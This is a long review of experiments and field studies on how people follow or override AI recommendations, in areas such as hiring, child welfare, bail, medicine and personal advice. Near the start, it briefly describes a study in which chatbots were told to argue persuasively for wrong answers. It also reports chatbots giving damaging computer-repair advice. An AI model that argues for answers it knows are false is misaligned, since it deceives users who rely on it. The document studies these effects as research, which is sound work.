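People who can't tell good advice from bad can also fail to benefit from good advice. In another trial, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the trial did not test why the doctors gained so little. Sánchez suggests that doctors can't easily tell when to accept a diagnosis because checking one takes much the same reasoning as making one. When software marks a spot on a scan, a doctor can check it quickly by looking at it.

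### Errors that are hard to see

Some wrong answers are hard for even a fluent chatbot to defend. One of Jones and colleagues' questions asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as large as on day ten. The answer is day nine, but the researchers instructed some of the chatbots to argue for day five. In 54% of those conversations, the chatbot admitted that its answer was wrong.

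People can also recognize a bad adviser from implausible numbers. Yaniv and Kleinberger found in 2000 that people who received advice on the dates of historical events could judge its quality to some extent without feedback. They speculated that this was partly because some advice was obviously bad. For example, someone told that the US Constitution dates from 1450 has good reason to doubt the adviser's next answer. A choice between two options gives people much less evidence about the adviser, since both options usually seem possible.

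Unfair recommendations can be especially hard to detect because each one may seem reasonable by itself. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied this with 528 people who screened résumés for 16 jobs. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men, and two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). An earlier group of raters had judged these four men's work histories to be about equally good. The fifth candidate was unqualified, so participants who chose only qualified candidates had to pick two from one group and one from the other.

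Participants first chose without AI. They then saw simulated AI recommendations, some of them fair and some racially biased. In the most biased version, the AI recommended both of the qualified candidates from one group and neither from the other:

| Type of job | Group the AI favored | Chose two from that group without AI | Chose two from that group with biased AI | Net share of other choices changed |
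|---|---|---|---|---|
| High status | White | 49% | 90% | 81% |
| High status | Non-White | 51% | 91% | 81% |
| Low status | White | 41% | 85% | 74% |
| Low status | Non-White | 59% | 86% | 67% |

When the AI had a milder bias, favoring one group roughly three-quarters of the time, participants' choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations.

These effects are very large, but the candidates were about equally qualified, so participants could reasonably follow the AI to break a tie without ignoring evidence that it was wrong. The harm came from the pattern of recommendations, and each participant saw only one example of the most severe bias. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment can't show whether people would have accepted him on its advice. It does show how a company could discriminate against a whole group of applicants even when a person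 approves every decision.

Participants who said the AI's recommendations were poor were still strongly influenced by some of them. Among those who said the recommendations weren't important to their decisions, choices shifted by only about 4 percentage points when severe bias matched common stereotypes, such as by favoring White candidates for high-status jobs, but by about 49 points when it went against them. These participants may have been watching only for the familiar kind of discrimination. Wilson and colleagues found these results in an exploratory analysis, so they need further testing.

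### Evidence that doesn't come from the system

Some of the best evidence that people can catch a system's mistakes comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used government records to score each case's risk from 1 to 20. The tool also marked some of the riskiest cases as "mandatory" investigations, though staff could decline these if a supervisor approved.

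The county later discovered that a technical fault had been producing wrong scores, often because the tool read zeros for families who had a history in the records. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff had done.

Staff investigated 66% of all the cases that the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake. Since the 66% includes the mistakes, the rate for correctly marked cases must have been somewhat higher, making the gap between correct and mistaken flags more than nine points. That gap is still fairly modest, and staff investigated more than half of the mistakenly marked cases. Some of those families would have been investigated even without the tool. The researchers couldn't recreate the faulty scores for cases from before August 2016, so they couldn't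 calculate how often staff made the same errors without the tool.

Staff were much better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. After investigation, social workers decided that more than half of the families in the underscored cases needed services, compared with 15% in the other cases. Staff investigated cases that should have had a mandatory flag about equally often whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

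The tool did influence staff. Before its introduction, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have deserved a mandatory flag, and afterward they investigated 71%. Staff who ignored the scores would also have appeared very good at catching the wrong ones, but these staff seem to have used the scores without relying on them completely.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think having other evidence helped staff. Staff knew what the caller had said, and they could open the same records that the tool was misreading. They had also done the job without the tool, so they knew how to interpret those records. New staff who learn the job with the scores in front of them might do worse. The study can't separate these explanations, because nobody varied the conditions under which staff worked.

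It is less clear why staff caught so few of the scores that were too high, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. Staff may have worried more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a family needlessly, as McLaughlin and Spiess's model of blame would predict. The need for a supervisor's approval would also have discouraged them from overriding a high score. And a history that the tool has missed may be easier to spot in a file than a reason to lower the score.

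### Judges who override an algorithm

Judges in a large mid-Atlantic city did much worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases in which 62 judges received an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant before trial. Defendants went free in 54% of the cases where the algorithm recommended detention and stayed in jail in 12% of those where it recommended release. The researchers count both as overrides, although some outcomes depended on whether the defendant could pay bail.

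A judge may override the algorithm because she wants to release more people than its designers did, so an override is not necessarily a mistake, even if the released defendant is later arrested. To allow for this, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 15 of them miss a court date or are arrested again. If releasing the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have led to only 13 such cases, the judge chose worse than the algorithm would have, and leniency can't explain the difference because the number released is the same.

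Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers had to estimate it. They relied on the court assigning cases to judges almost at random, which meant that different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and the outcomes of those cases show roughly how such defendants behave. The researchers extrapolated from the pattern across judges to estimate what would have happened if everyone below that score had been released.

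About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release, an increase of about 15%. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crime, so judges' greater concern about dangerous defendants probably doesn't explain them.

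The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They had about as many years of experience as the rest and overrode the algorithm about as often for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less successful judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

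The less successful judges also reacted more to irrelevant events, such as the arrest of an unrelated defendant for a violent crime, discussed in the previous section. The graph accompanying NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the research, shows their release rate falling by as much as 12 percentage points after such a case, with no similar drop among the better judges. To benefit from extra information, people therefore also need to know which parts of it to ignore.

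The judges had a harder task than the hotline staff. When a score leaves out a family's history, a careful person can catch the error by checking the file. The judges were trying to predict what someone would do in the future, and to do it better than an algorithm that was working properly. They also had less evidence of their own. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes and involved few questions. They could find out about misconduct by people they had released, but could never learn whether someone they had detained would have stayed out of trouble.

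Closer public attention doesn't seem to make up for these disadvantages. A follow-up paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), found that judges running for reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before an election, possibly because they feared blame for releasing the wrong person. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterward. Rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the judges followed the algorithm more often without getting noticeably better at knowing when to follow it.

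## Do wording, order and layout change how closely people follow?

People rarely choose how an AI recommendation is presented to them. Whoever builds the software decides whether the screen shows "high risk" or "call the police", whether the advice appears before or after the person has thought about the case, and how much explanation comes with it. If changing these details made people reject more bad recommendations, it would be an easy way to reduce harm.

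However, a design can have that effect simply by making people reject more recommendations, good and bad alike. Most of the features researchers have tested mainly change how much people follow recommendations, rather than how well they tell good ones from bad ones.

### Telling people what to do or describing the risk

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, showed 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants decided whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told them to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent, and randomly varied whether the summary described him as Black or White and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

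Some participants worked alone, and others saw a language model's output. Some of those who saw the output got a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", while the rest only saw certain calls flagged for risk of violence. The researchers had trained one version of the model to suggest the police much more often for Black and Muslim men, while another version treated the groups alike.

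Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts were significantly more likely to call the police for Black or Muslim men. With biased recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for Black men as for White men, and about 1.5 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. Non-experts showed similar or slightly larger differences. When the biased model only flagged calls and made no recommendation, these differences were no longer significant in either group.

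The next table gives the odds that participants called the police when the model pointed that way, relative to when it didn't:

| Participants | Model | Recommendation | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Unbiased | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Clinicians | Biased | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Non-experts | Unbiased | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Non-experts | Biased | 3.8 | 1.0 |

An odds ratio of 1 means the advice made no difference. If half of people would call the police without the advice, an odds ratio of 2.8 would raise that share to about 74%, and 1.6 would raise it to about 62%.

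The flag and the recommendation contained nearly the same information, because the instructions had already linked violence to calling the police. So the wording seems to have an effect of its own, much as Kentucky's recommendation influenced judges who could already hear the risk level. But part of the effect may have come from the layout, because recommendations appeared on every call, while participants in the flag groups saw nothing on calls the model rated safe.

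Clinicians clearly followed the models less when the advice came as flags, but it is less certain that flags helped them tell good advice from bad. They followed the unbiased model's flags to some extent and ignored the biased model's, which suggests that they could still notice when something was wrong. Adam and colleagues think the biased model may have flagged so many calls that clinicians found it unreasonable. But each of these groups had only about 80 clinicians, and the difference between them is borderline statistically significant. The calls also had no agreed right answers, so the experiment can't show whether flags led to better decisions on individual cases.

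### Adding a recommendation to a summary of the facts

In an emergency, removing the AI's recommendation may also remove something useful. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* with 35 clinicians trained in trauma care. The clinicians listened to reports on 12 simulated patients, with a countdown running, and decided whether each needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They had no AI support for some patients. For others, a display summarized the patient's information as it came in and sometimes also added a recommendation at the end.

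The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendation as with no AI. They were about 1.3 times as high with the summary alone, but that increase could be due to chance. These results don't show that adding the recommendation helped, because the difference between the two displays could also be due to chance.

The timing of the answers is another reason for doubt. Clinicians often settled on an answer before the report finished, and so before any recommendation appeared. These early answers were already more accurate for patients whose report would end with a recommendation (64% correct) than for patients whose report had only a summary (55%). Some of that gap arose because clinicians who corrected a mistake after seeing the recommendation no longer counted among the early answers, but there were too few of them to explain all of it.

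The experiment does give a small sign that clinicians could tell right recommendations from wrong ones. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong. When a right recommendation appeared, 15 of the 66 clinicians who already had a wrong answer switched to the right one. When a wrong recommendation appeared, only 2 of the 31 who already had a right answer gave it up. Most clinicians in both groups kept the answer they had.

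### Answering before or after seeing the AI

Software can show its advice along with the case, or hold it back until the person has answered. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested both arrangements on 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the output and could revise them.

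The radiologists who answered first hardly changed their minds. They revised only 5% of the answers that disagreed with the AI. These revisions also make it possible to estimate how often they would have agreed with the AI anyway:

| When radiologists saw the AI | Share of AI-flagged findings they marked as present |
|---|---|
| Not yet (first answers) | About 61% |
| After answering | 65% |
| From the start | 71% |

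Most of the 71% following rate is therefore agreement that would have existed without the AI. Of the flagged findings that radiologists would otherwise have left unmarked, the AI led them to mark roughly 10% when they saw its output after their own reading, and 26% when they saw it from the start. These percentages are rough because the groups were small and contained different people.

A second comparison in the same study also supports an effect of order. The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%, so findings just above and just below that cutoff were almost equally likely to be real. For findings near that cutoff, a flag made radiologists 24 percentage points more likely to mark the finding if they saw the AI from the start, but 11 points more likely if they gave their own answer first. The effect of order came mainly from findings that were not life-threatening. For those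 that were, radiologists accepted 67% of flags when they saw them from the start and 65% when they answered first.

Radiologists who saw the AI's answer from the start followed it slightly more often than those who answered before seeing it, but the two groups were about equally good at telling when it was right. On the findings where experts usually agree, those who saw it from the start matched it 96% of the time when it was right and 38% when it was wrong, compared with 94% and 34% for those who answered first. Both groups matched the AI about 60 percentage points more often when it was right, and much of that gap exists because radiologists can often read an X-ray correctly by themselves.

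If seeing the AI's advice first or second affects only how much people follow it, the better order depends on how good the AI is. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial of clinicians working through diagnostic cases, the AI alone scored 87%. Clinicians scored 85% with the AI as a first opinion, 82% with it as a second opinion and 75% without it. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. With a worse AI, the same readiness to follow would have lowered their accuracy.

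Other studies show the same trade-off. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reviews research in which answering first reduced reliance on wrong recommendations, but also made experts less likely to use an AI that was more accurate than they were. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians rarely abandoned a right answer after seeing the AI's answer, but they also didn't get the full benefit of its advice. They included the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases with the AI's help, compared with 37.2% for clinicians without it and 77.1% for the model alone.

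Seeing advice first can push people away from it. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) compared, across five studies, people who formed their own estimate before receiving advice with people who received the advice first. Those who saw the advice first gave fewer estimates close to it, the opposite of what anchoring predicts. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, they moved away from sensible, middle-of-the-road advice, while people who answered first were more accurate and less influenced by bad advice. Answering first seems to have helped people tell good advice from bad. These were numerical estimates, though, and people can adjust a number slightly away from advice more easily than they can a yes-or-no diagnosis.

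Time pressure may strengthen the influence of whatever comes first. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two experiments. In one, people saw the AI's prediction at the start, and with more time they moved further from wrong predictions. In the other, people answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, and with more time they became more willing to switch to the AI's answer. So a hurried person who sees the AI's answer first may stay too close to it, and one who answers first may not reconsider.

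### What comes first on the page

Websites make a similar choice when they put an AI summary above the material it summarizes. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people Amazon products such as a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after seeing either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and once more after seeing the other. The researchers had edited the summaries to make them clearly positive or negative.

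The summary moved opinions by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, but by only 0.4 when it came after. The influence of the reviews didn't depend on their position. Negative summaries shown first had the largest effect, about 1.5 points. Participants had read only the seller's description by then, so most probably thought fairly well of the product, which left room for their opinions to fall.

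When the reviews contradicted a summary that people had already seen, opinions moved back toward the reviews. This gives some protection, but only to shoppers who go on to read the reviews. Participants also underestimated how much the summaries influenced them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in about 16% of cases, but it moved their opinions more than the reviews did in about 28%. These results don't measure discrimination between good and bad summaries, because the researchers didn't test whether the summaries were accurate.

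### How 40% and 80% can both be right

People in judge-advisor studies move their answers about 40% of the way toward the advice, while Shaw and Nave's participants followed a chatbot's wrong answers about 80% of the time. Order could explain part of this difference, because people in judge-advisor studies commit to an answer before they see any advice, while Shaw and Nave's participants could consult the chatbot straight away.

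But the difference in behavior is smaller than the gap between the two figures. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people without the chatbot got about 54% of the problems wrong. Suppose those who consulted it would have made mistakes just as often on their own, and that their mistakes would have matched the chatbot's tempting wrong answers. If its wrong advice then changed 40% of the answers they would have got right, the rate of following it would be 54% + 0.40 × 46%, or about 72%. To reach the observed 80%, the advice would have to change about 56% of those answers.

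The remaining gap of about 16 points would be due to order and everything else. Order made about that much difference among the veterinary radiologists, but their task was so different that the match may be a coincidence. People who answer first can also switch close to 40% of the time. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, then saw an AI's suggestion, and switched 42.9% of the time when it disagreed with them. The longer they had spent on their first decision, the less likely they were to switch.

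However, answering first is not a reliable safeguard. Jones and colleagues' participants all committed to an answer before talking with a chatbot, but on questions they were very unsure about, most of them gave it up afterwards.

### Preselected answers

People may be more likely to follow an AI's choice if the software has already selected it. Very few experiments seem to have compared a preselected AI choice with the same choice offered as a suggestion. The default order for palliative care made consultations much more common, but Parikh and colleagues compared it with usual care, not with a recommendation that doctors had to act on themselves.

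*Think Before You Accept* (2026) comes fairly close to testing preselected options. Some students accepted or rejected each of an AI's suggestions for their writing separately, while others could accept or reject the whole batch at once, as most commercial writing tools allow. A problem with the batch version kept some students from making informed choices about individual suggestions, so the researchers used that group only as a rough baseline. Accepting a batch also takes a deliberate click, while keeping a preselected option does not.

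Preselecting an AI's recommendation could have a small or large effect. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that people may already treat any recommendation as a default action, so preselecting it might add little. But White and colleagues found that ordinary defaults have the clearest advantage when people decide quickly. A preselected AI choice could therefore influence a busy doctor much more than a study participant with time to think.

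Some experiments have preselected an option other than the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues set every finding to "no" by default, so radiologists had to click to accept an AI flag. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues asked people to make financial decisions, gave them AI advice and then showed them the question again with their first answer filled in. Among participants who didn't consider themselves experts and always received advice, 73% still switched to the AI's choice. AI advice can therefore strongly influence people even when its choice isn't preselected. It is still unknown how many more people would follow a bad choice if it were already selected.

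Displaying advice automatically is a weaker kind of default, since the person still has to act on it. It seems to have made little difference in two experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues. Participants said "I don't know" about as rarely in the experiment where they had to request the AI's answer as in the one where it appeared automatically.

### Reasons and detail

Explanations are supposed to help people judge whether advice is right, but they can also just make it more convincing. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this with 240 people who judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. An AI gave a verdict on each car based on its photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the verdict. Others also saw an explanation, the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs alone and the specifications alone, or all of these.

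| Advice | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Discrimination | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 12 points | 61.8% |
| Verdict, separate assessments and explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 13 points | 66.9% |

The richer advice made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The fall in overrides could be due to chance when all four versions are compared, but there is no sign that people became better at recognizing errors. Their decisions improved because the AI was right about 75% of the cars, so following it more often usually helped. By the same figures, the richer advice would have made decisions worse if the AI had been right less than about 47% of the time.

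The separate assessments had an effect only when they agreed. People took the agreement as a sign that the verdict was right, but the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether its assessments agreed or not. In practice, agreement between sources often is a sign of accuracy, so the participants' instinct was reasonable. But a system can exploit that instinct to gain influence, by showing agreement that isn't evidence of accuracy.

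Explanations alone did somewhat better. With them, people followed 74.6% of right advice, up from 69.9%, and overrode 37.7% of wrong advice, down from 40.0%, a small drop that could easily be chance. But the effect of explanations didn't differ reliably between right and wrong advice, so this isn't good evidence that they helped people tell the two apart.

In two studies where people answered before seeing the AI's answer, explanations made them more likely to change their minds. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, a bar chart showing which factors mattered most multiplied the odds of switching by about 4.9 compared with no explanation, and a text description multiplied them by 6.5. The text had less effect on people already familiar with AI. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), the odds that people classifying news articles changed their answer were about three times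 as high after a detailed explanation as after a brief one. For some articles, the AI's label also differed between the two versions, so length may not be the only cause.

Radiologists seem to offer a more hopeful case. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 of them to diagnose 20 patients from short descriptions and scans. One group worked alone. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

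| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Matched GPT-4's wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct.)

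Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors notice the model's errors. But radiologists who saw the reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with almost no explanation. Some of the benefit came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step. The format still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this, but in the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, radiologists who saw the reasoning did not do significantly better than those who saw the other formats.

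The list of five is a surprising failure, because doctors consider several diagnoses to avoid fixing on one too early. But GPT-4's errors fell on different cases in each format, and some radiologists would have made the same mistakes alone. The high figures may therefore be due as much to which cases GPT-4 got wrong as to the list format.

Giving reasons can also make people more willing to follow an AI on moral questions, which facts can't settle. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people dilemmas such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In most of the dilemmas, the advice participants received contradicted what people usually chose. Some participants heard answers without reasons from what they believed was an AI. Others heard the same voice add a sentence or two about an ethical principle. Others joined a video call in which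 six people working for the researchers all gave the unusual answer.

On the researchers' index, where lower scores mean more conformity, participants averaged 1.56 when the AI gave only answers, 1.23 when it also gave reasons, and 1.12 with the six people. A single AI voice with brief reasons therefore had almost as much influence as a unanimous group. Participants didn't know that the AI was a set of recorded messages played by a member of staff. The researchers call the result conformity, though some participants may have found the reasons persuasive. The six people gave no reasons, so the comparison can't show whether an AI's reasons are more persuasive than a person's.

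### Declining to answer and expressing doubt

An AI that admits its limits might encourage people to think for themselves, but it might also make them trust the advice it does give. Wolczynski and colleagues tested one way of admitting limits in an experiment with 455 people, who made eight decisions about matters such as credit cards and retirement savings. One group received advice on every decision. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when it judged that its input would help, and for two of the decisions this group saw the message "No advice available".

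Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, which showed whether the earlier silences had changed how people responded:

| Participants | AI that always advised | AI that sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as experts | 38.2% switched to its choice | 53.3% switched |
| Others | 73.4% switched | 68.1% switched |

The fall among people who didn't consider themselves experts could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' responses probably isn't. Self-rated experts may find it tiring to keep comparing an AI's opinion with their own, and participants' reports of mental effort fit this explanation. Or the AI that always advised may have annoyed them. On two of the decisions where the other AI stayed silent, the one that always advised could recommend a different option even when the participant had already made a good choice.

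The experiment shows a change in how closely people followed the AI, but not in how well they told good advice from bad, because the AI's advice was never wrong. Each decision had two good options, and whenever the AI gave advice, it recommended one of them. It declined to advise at random, so whether it declined was unrelated to the quality of the rest of its advice. If a real system withheld its least reliable advice, experts would have good reason to follow the rest more closely, but if it withheld advice for some other reason, they might trust it more without good reason.

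Doubt expressed in words seems to have a different effect. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, cite earlier research by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on a language model's answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure". Wolczynski and colleagues describe the same line of research as reducing overreliance, which is a narrower claim because overreliance means following wrong advice. Doubt expressed mainly on wrong answers would help people tell good advice from bad, but doubt on every answer would make them reject good advice too. The benefit therefore depends on whether the model is less sure when it is wrong.

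Zheng and colleagues' own experiment found that an AI can seem careful while making its users less careful. They gave 180 people everyday tasks, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. For half of them, the AI asked two questions about their preferences before answering, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Each participant received three answers, two of which broke a stated requirement.

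People who had answered the AI's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking its answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones, although they didn't report trusting AI more in general. They were especially likely to miss a mistake on a subject the AI had asked about. For example, if it had asked who would install the lock, they were more likely to accept an installation date that was too late.

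## Do people act on AI recommendations outside the laboratory?

A bad recommendation usually does harm only after a person agrees with it, decides to follow it and carries it out. Someone who asks a chatbot about back pain may agree that she should exercise every morning, decide to start on Monday and never do it. People can also follow a recommendation they disagree with, as when a doctor who fears blame orders a recommended scan she thinks is pointless.

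In most laboratory experiments, people agree with a recommendation, decide to follow it and act on it in a single step. Shaw and Nave's participants did all three when they typed in a chatbot's answer to a reasoning problem. Outside the laboratory, how separate these steps are depends on the setting. A person who takes a chatbot's advice about her career has to do all the work herself. A doctor signs an order and other people carry it out. A programmer who approves a command from a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, sees it take effect immediately.

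### Personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most participants spent 20 minutes talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships. A control group talked with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

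Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The rate was above 60% when the advice was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming, and 62% among people who described their problem as very severe. In the control group, 59.5% said they had followed the chatbot's advice about their hobbies.

These figures are hard to compare with the rates at which people follow recommendations in experiments, because nobody observed what the participants did. Some may have misremembered, and others may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Someone who tried only one of several suggestions could presumably also have answered "yes".

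The trial also doesn't show how many people would have taken the same steps without the chatbot. The control group only shows how often people follow advice about hobbies, so it can't tell us how often someone with a problem at work would have spoken to her manager anyway. People were more likely to report following advice that had surprised them, which is slight evidence that the chatbot changed behavior, but this is only a correlation.

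Following the advice did not make people noticeably better off than a chat about hobbies did. Those who discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the control group just after the conversation, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being than people who didn't, but the same was true when the advice was about hobbies. People who were ready to make changes in their lives may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

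The advice was also rarely unsafe. An automated filter checked every message before participants saw it and replaced any that looked harmful. The researchers later reviewed the flagged messages and judged 0.09% of all the chatbot's messages potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. The trial therefore shows that people are willing to act on ordinary, mostly sensible advice about serious matters, but it can't show whether they would have noticed dangerous advice, because they never received any.

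People who use chatbots for advice often go back for more. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model every day for five days. Participants' stated willingness to take its advice rose slightly from one day to the next. The study covers only the first two steps, since the researchers did not ask what people went on to do. On the first day, people were less willing to take advice from models instructed to personalize their answers. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, giving the chatbot personal information raised the rate at which participants reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. So it isn't clear that a chatbot gains much influence by knowing more about someone.

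### When chatbot advice goes wrong

Stories about people who were harmed by following a chatbot's advice rarely show how much the chatbot contributed. For *AI probably does lead to more computer security disasters*, Kayser-Bril (2026) asked German computer repair shops whether their customers had followed bad instructions from chatbots. Two shops had not seen a case, but Alexey Lavrov, a repairer in Munich, had seen several. Chatbots had encouraged people with damaged hard drives to run tests and restart the computer repeatedly, which can make the damage worse.

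If Lavrov is right, these customers went through all three steps. But the drives were already damaged, and nobody knows how much data a repairer could have saved if the owners had switched off the computer and brought it in. Some owners might have tried the same things after an ordinary web search. Repairers also see only the failures, because people who rescue their files with a chatbot's help have no reason to visit. Kayser-Bril thinks AI probably makes matters worse, but accepts that people who trust chatbots blindly might have done something foolish anyway.

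Some allegations are much more serious, including that conversations with chatbots have contributed to psychotic episodes and suicides. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues is little help in judging these because it tested one short conversation with members of the general public, while the alleged cases involve people in distress and often long periods of use.

### Doctors at work

Doctors record their decisions, so researchers don't have to rely on what doctors say they did. Tao, Zhou and colleagues tested a chatbot with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China (*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, 2026). The chatbot questioned patients for three or four minutes before their appointment, then wrote the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. A randomly chosen third of the patients saw the specialist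 without using the chatbot.

The specialists' notes gave the same diagnosis as the report, or one the report listed as a possibility, in 66.7% of cases. They disagreed with the report in less than 6%, and in the rest the specialist had written no diagnosis. So when specialists wrote a diagnosis, it matched the chatbot's at least 92% of the time.

Most of the specialists' agreement with the chatbot would probably have existed without its report, so the high following rate doesn't necessarily mean that they were copying it. The researchers trained a program to tell the notes of patients who had used the chatbot from those of patients who hadn't, and it did little better than guessing. They also found no significant differences between the two groups in diagnoses, tests or treatments.

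This is good evidence that specialists don't copy the chatbot wholesale, but weak evidence about whether its bad advice misleads them. If a chatbot and a specialist usually reach the same diagnosis, copying the chatbot hardly changes the notes. If wrong reports misled specialists in a few cases, those cases could easily go undetected among hundreds in which the report was right. Most of the specialists thought the reports affected their work. Of the 111, 72 found them useful for making decisions, and 63 of those 72 named the preliminary diagnoses among the most valuable features.

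To see what doctors do with wrong advice, researchers usually have to turn to simulations. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) asked 13 family doctors in Spain to hold 260 spoken consultations with patients played by an AI. In 140 of them, a second AI listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses as it went along. In the other 120, it produced suggestions but the doctor never saw them. This gives a direct measure of how often doctors would have made the same mistake unaided:

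| AI's main suggestion | Doctor's first diagnosis matched it when hidden | Matched it when shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 64% (47 of 73) | 82% (73 of 89) |
| Wrong | 40% (19 of 47) | 57% (29 of 51) |

(The top row assumes that the AI's suggestion was right in every consultation where the researchers did not count it as wrong.)

Doctors who saw a wrong suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis more than half the time, but most of those mistakes would have happened anyway. The suggestion changed roughly 28% of the diagnoses that would otherwise have differed from it. This effect could be due to chance, because each group had only about 50 cases. Seeing the suggestions raised agreement by about 17 percentage points whether they were right or wrong, so the doctors followed the AI more often but got no better at telling when it was right.

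The doctors still did better overall with the AI, because it was right more often than not. They included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with the AI and 65% without it. The benefit seemed to come from the hardest cases, while doctors did slightly worse with the AI on the easiest ones. But Cusacovich and colleagues defined a hard case as one that unassisted doctors had got wrong, so some cases may have counted as hard only because those doctors happened to make a mistake. The pattern needs testing with an independent measure of difficulty.

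Doctors did much better in a simulated intensive care unit, where researchers showed 38 specialists six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors examined a mannequin and its charts, chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, and then saw doses they believed came from an AI. For two of the patients, the researchers had deliberately made these doses far too high or too low. At the end, the researchers asked whether the doctor would stop the recommended treatment if it were about to start automatically.

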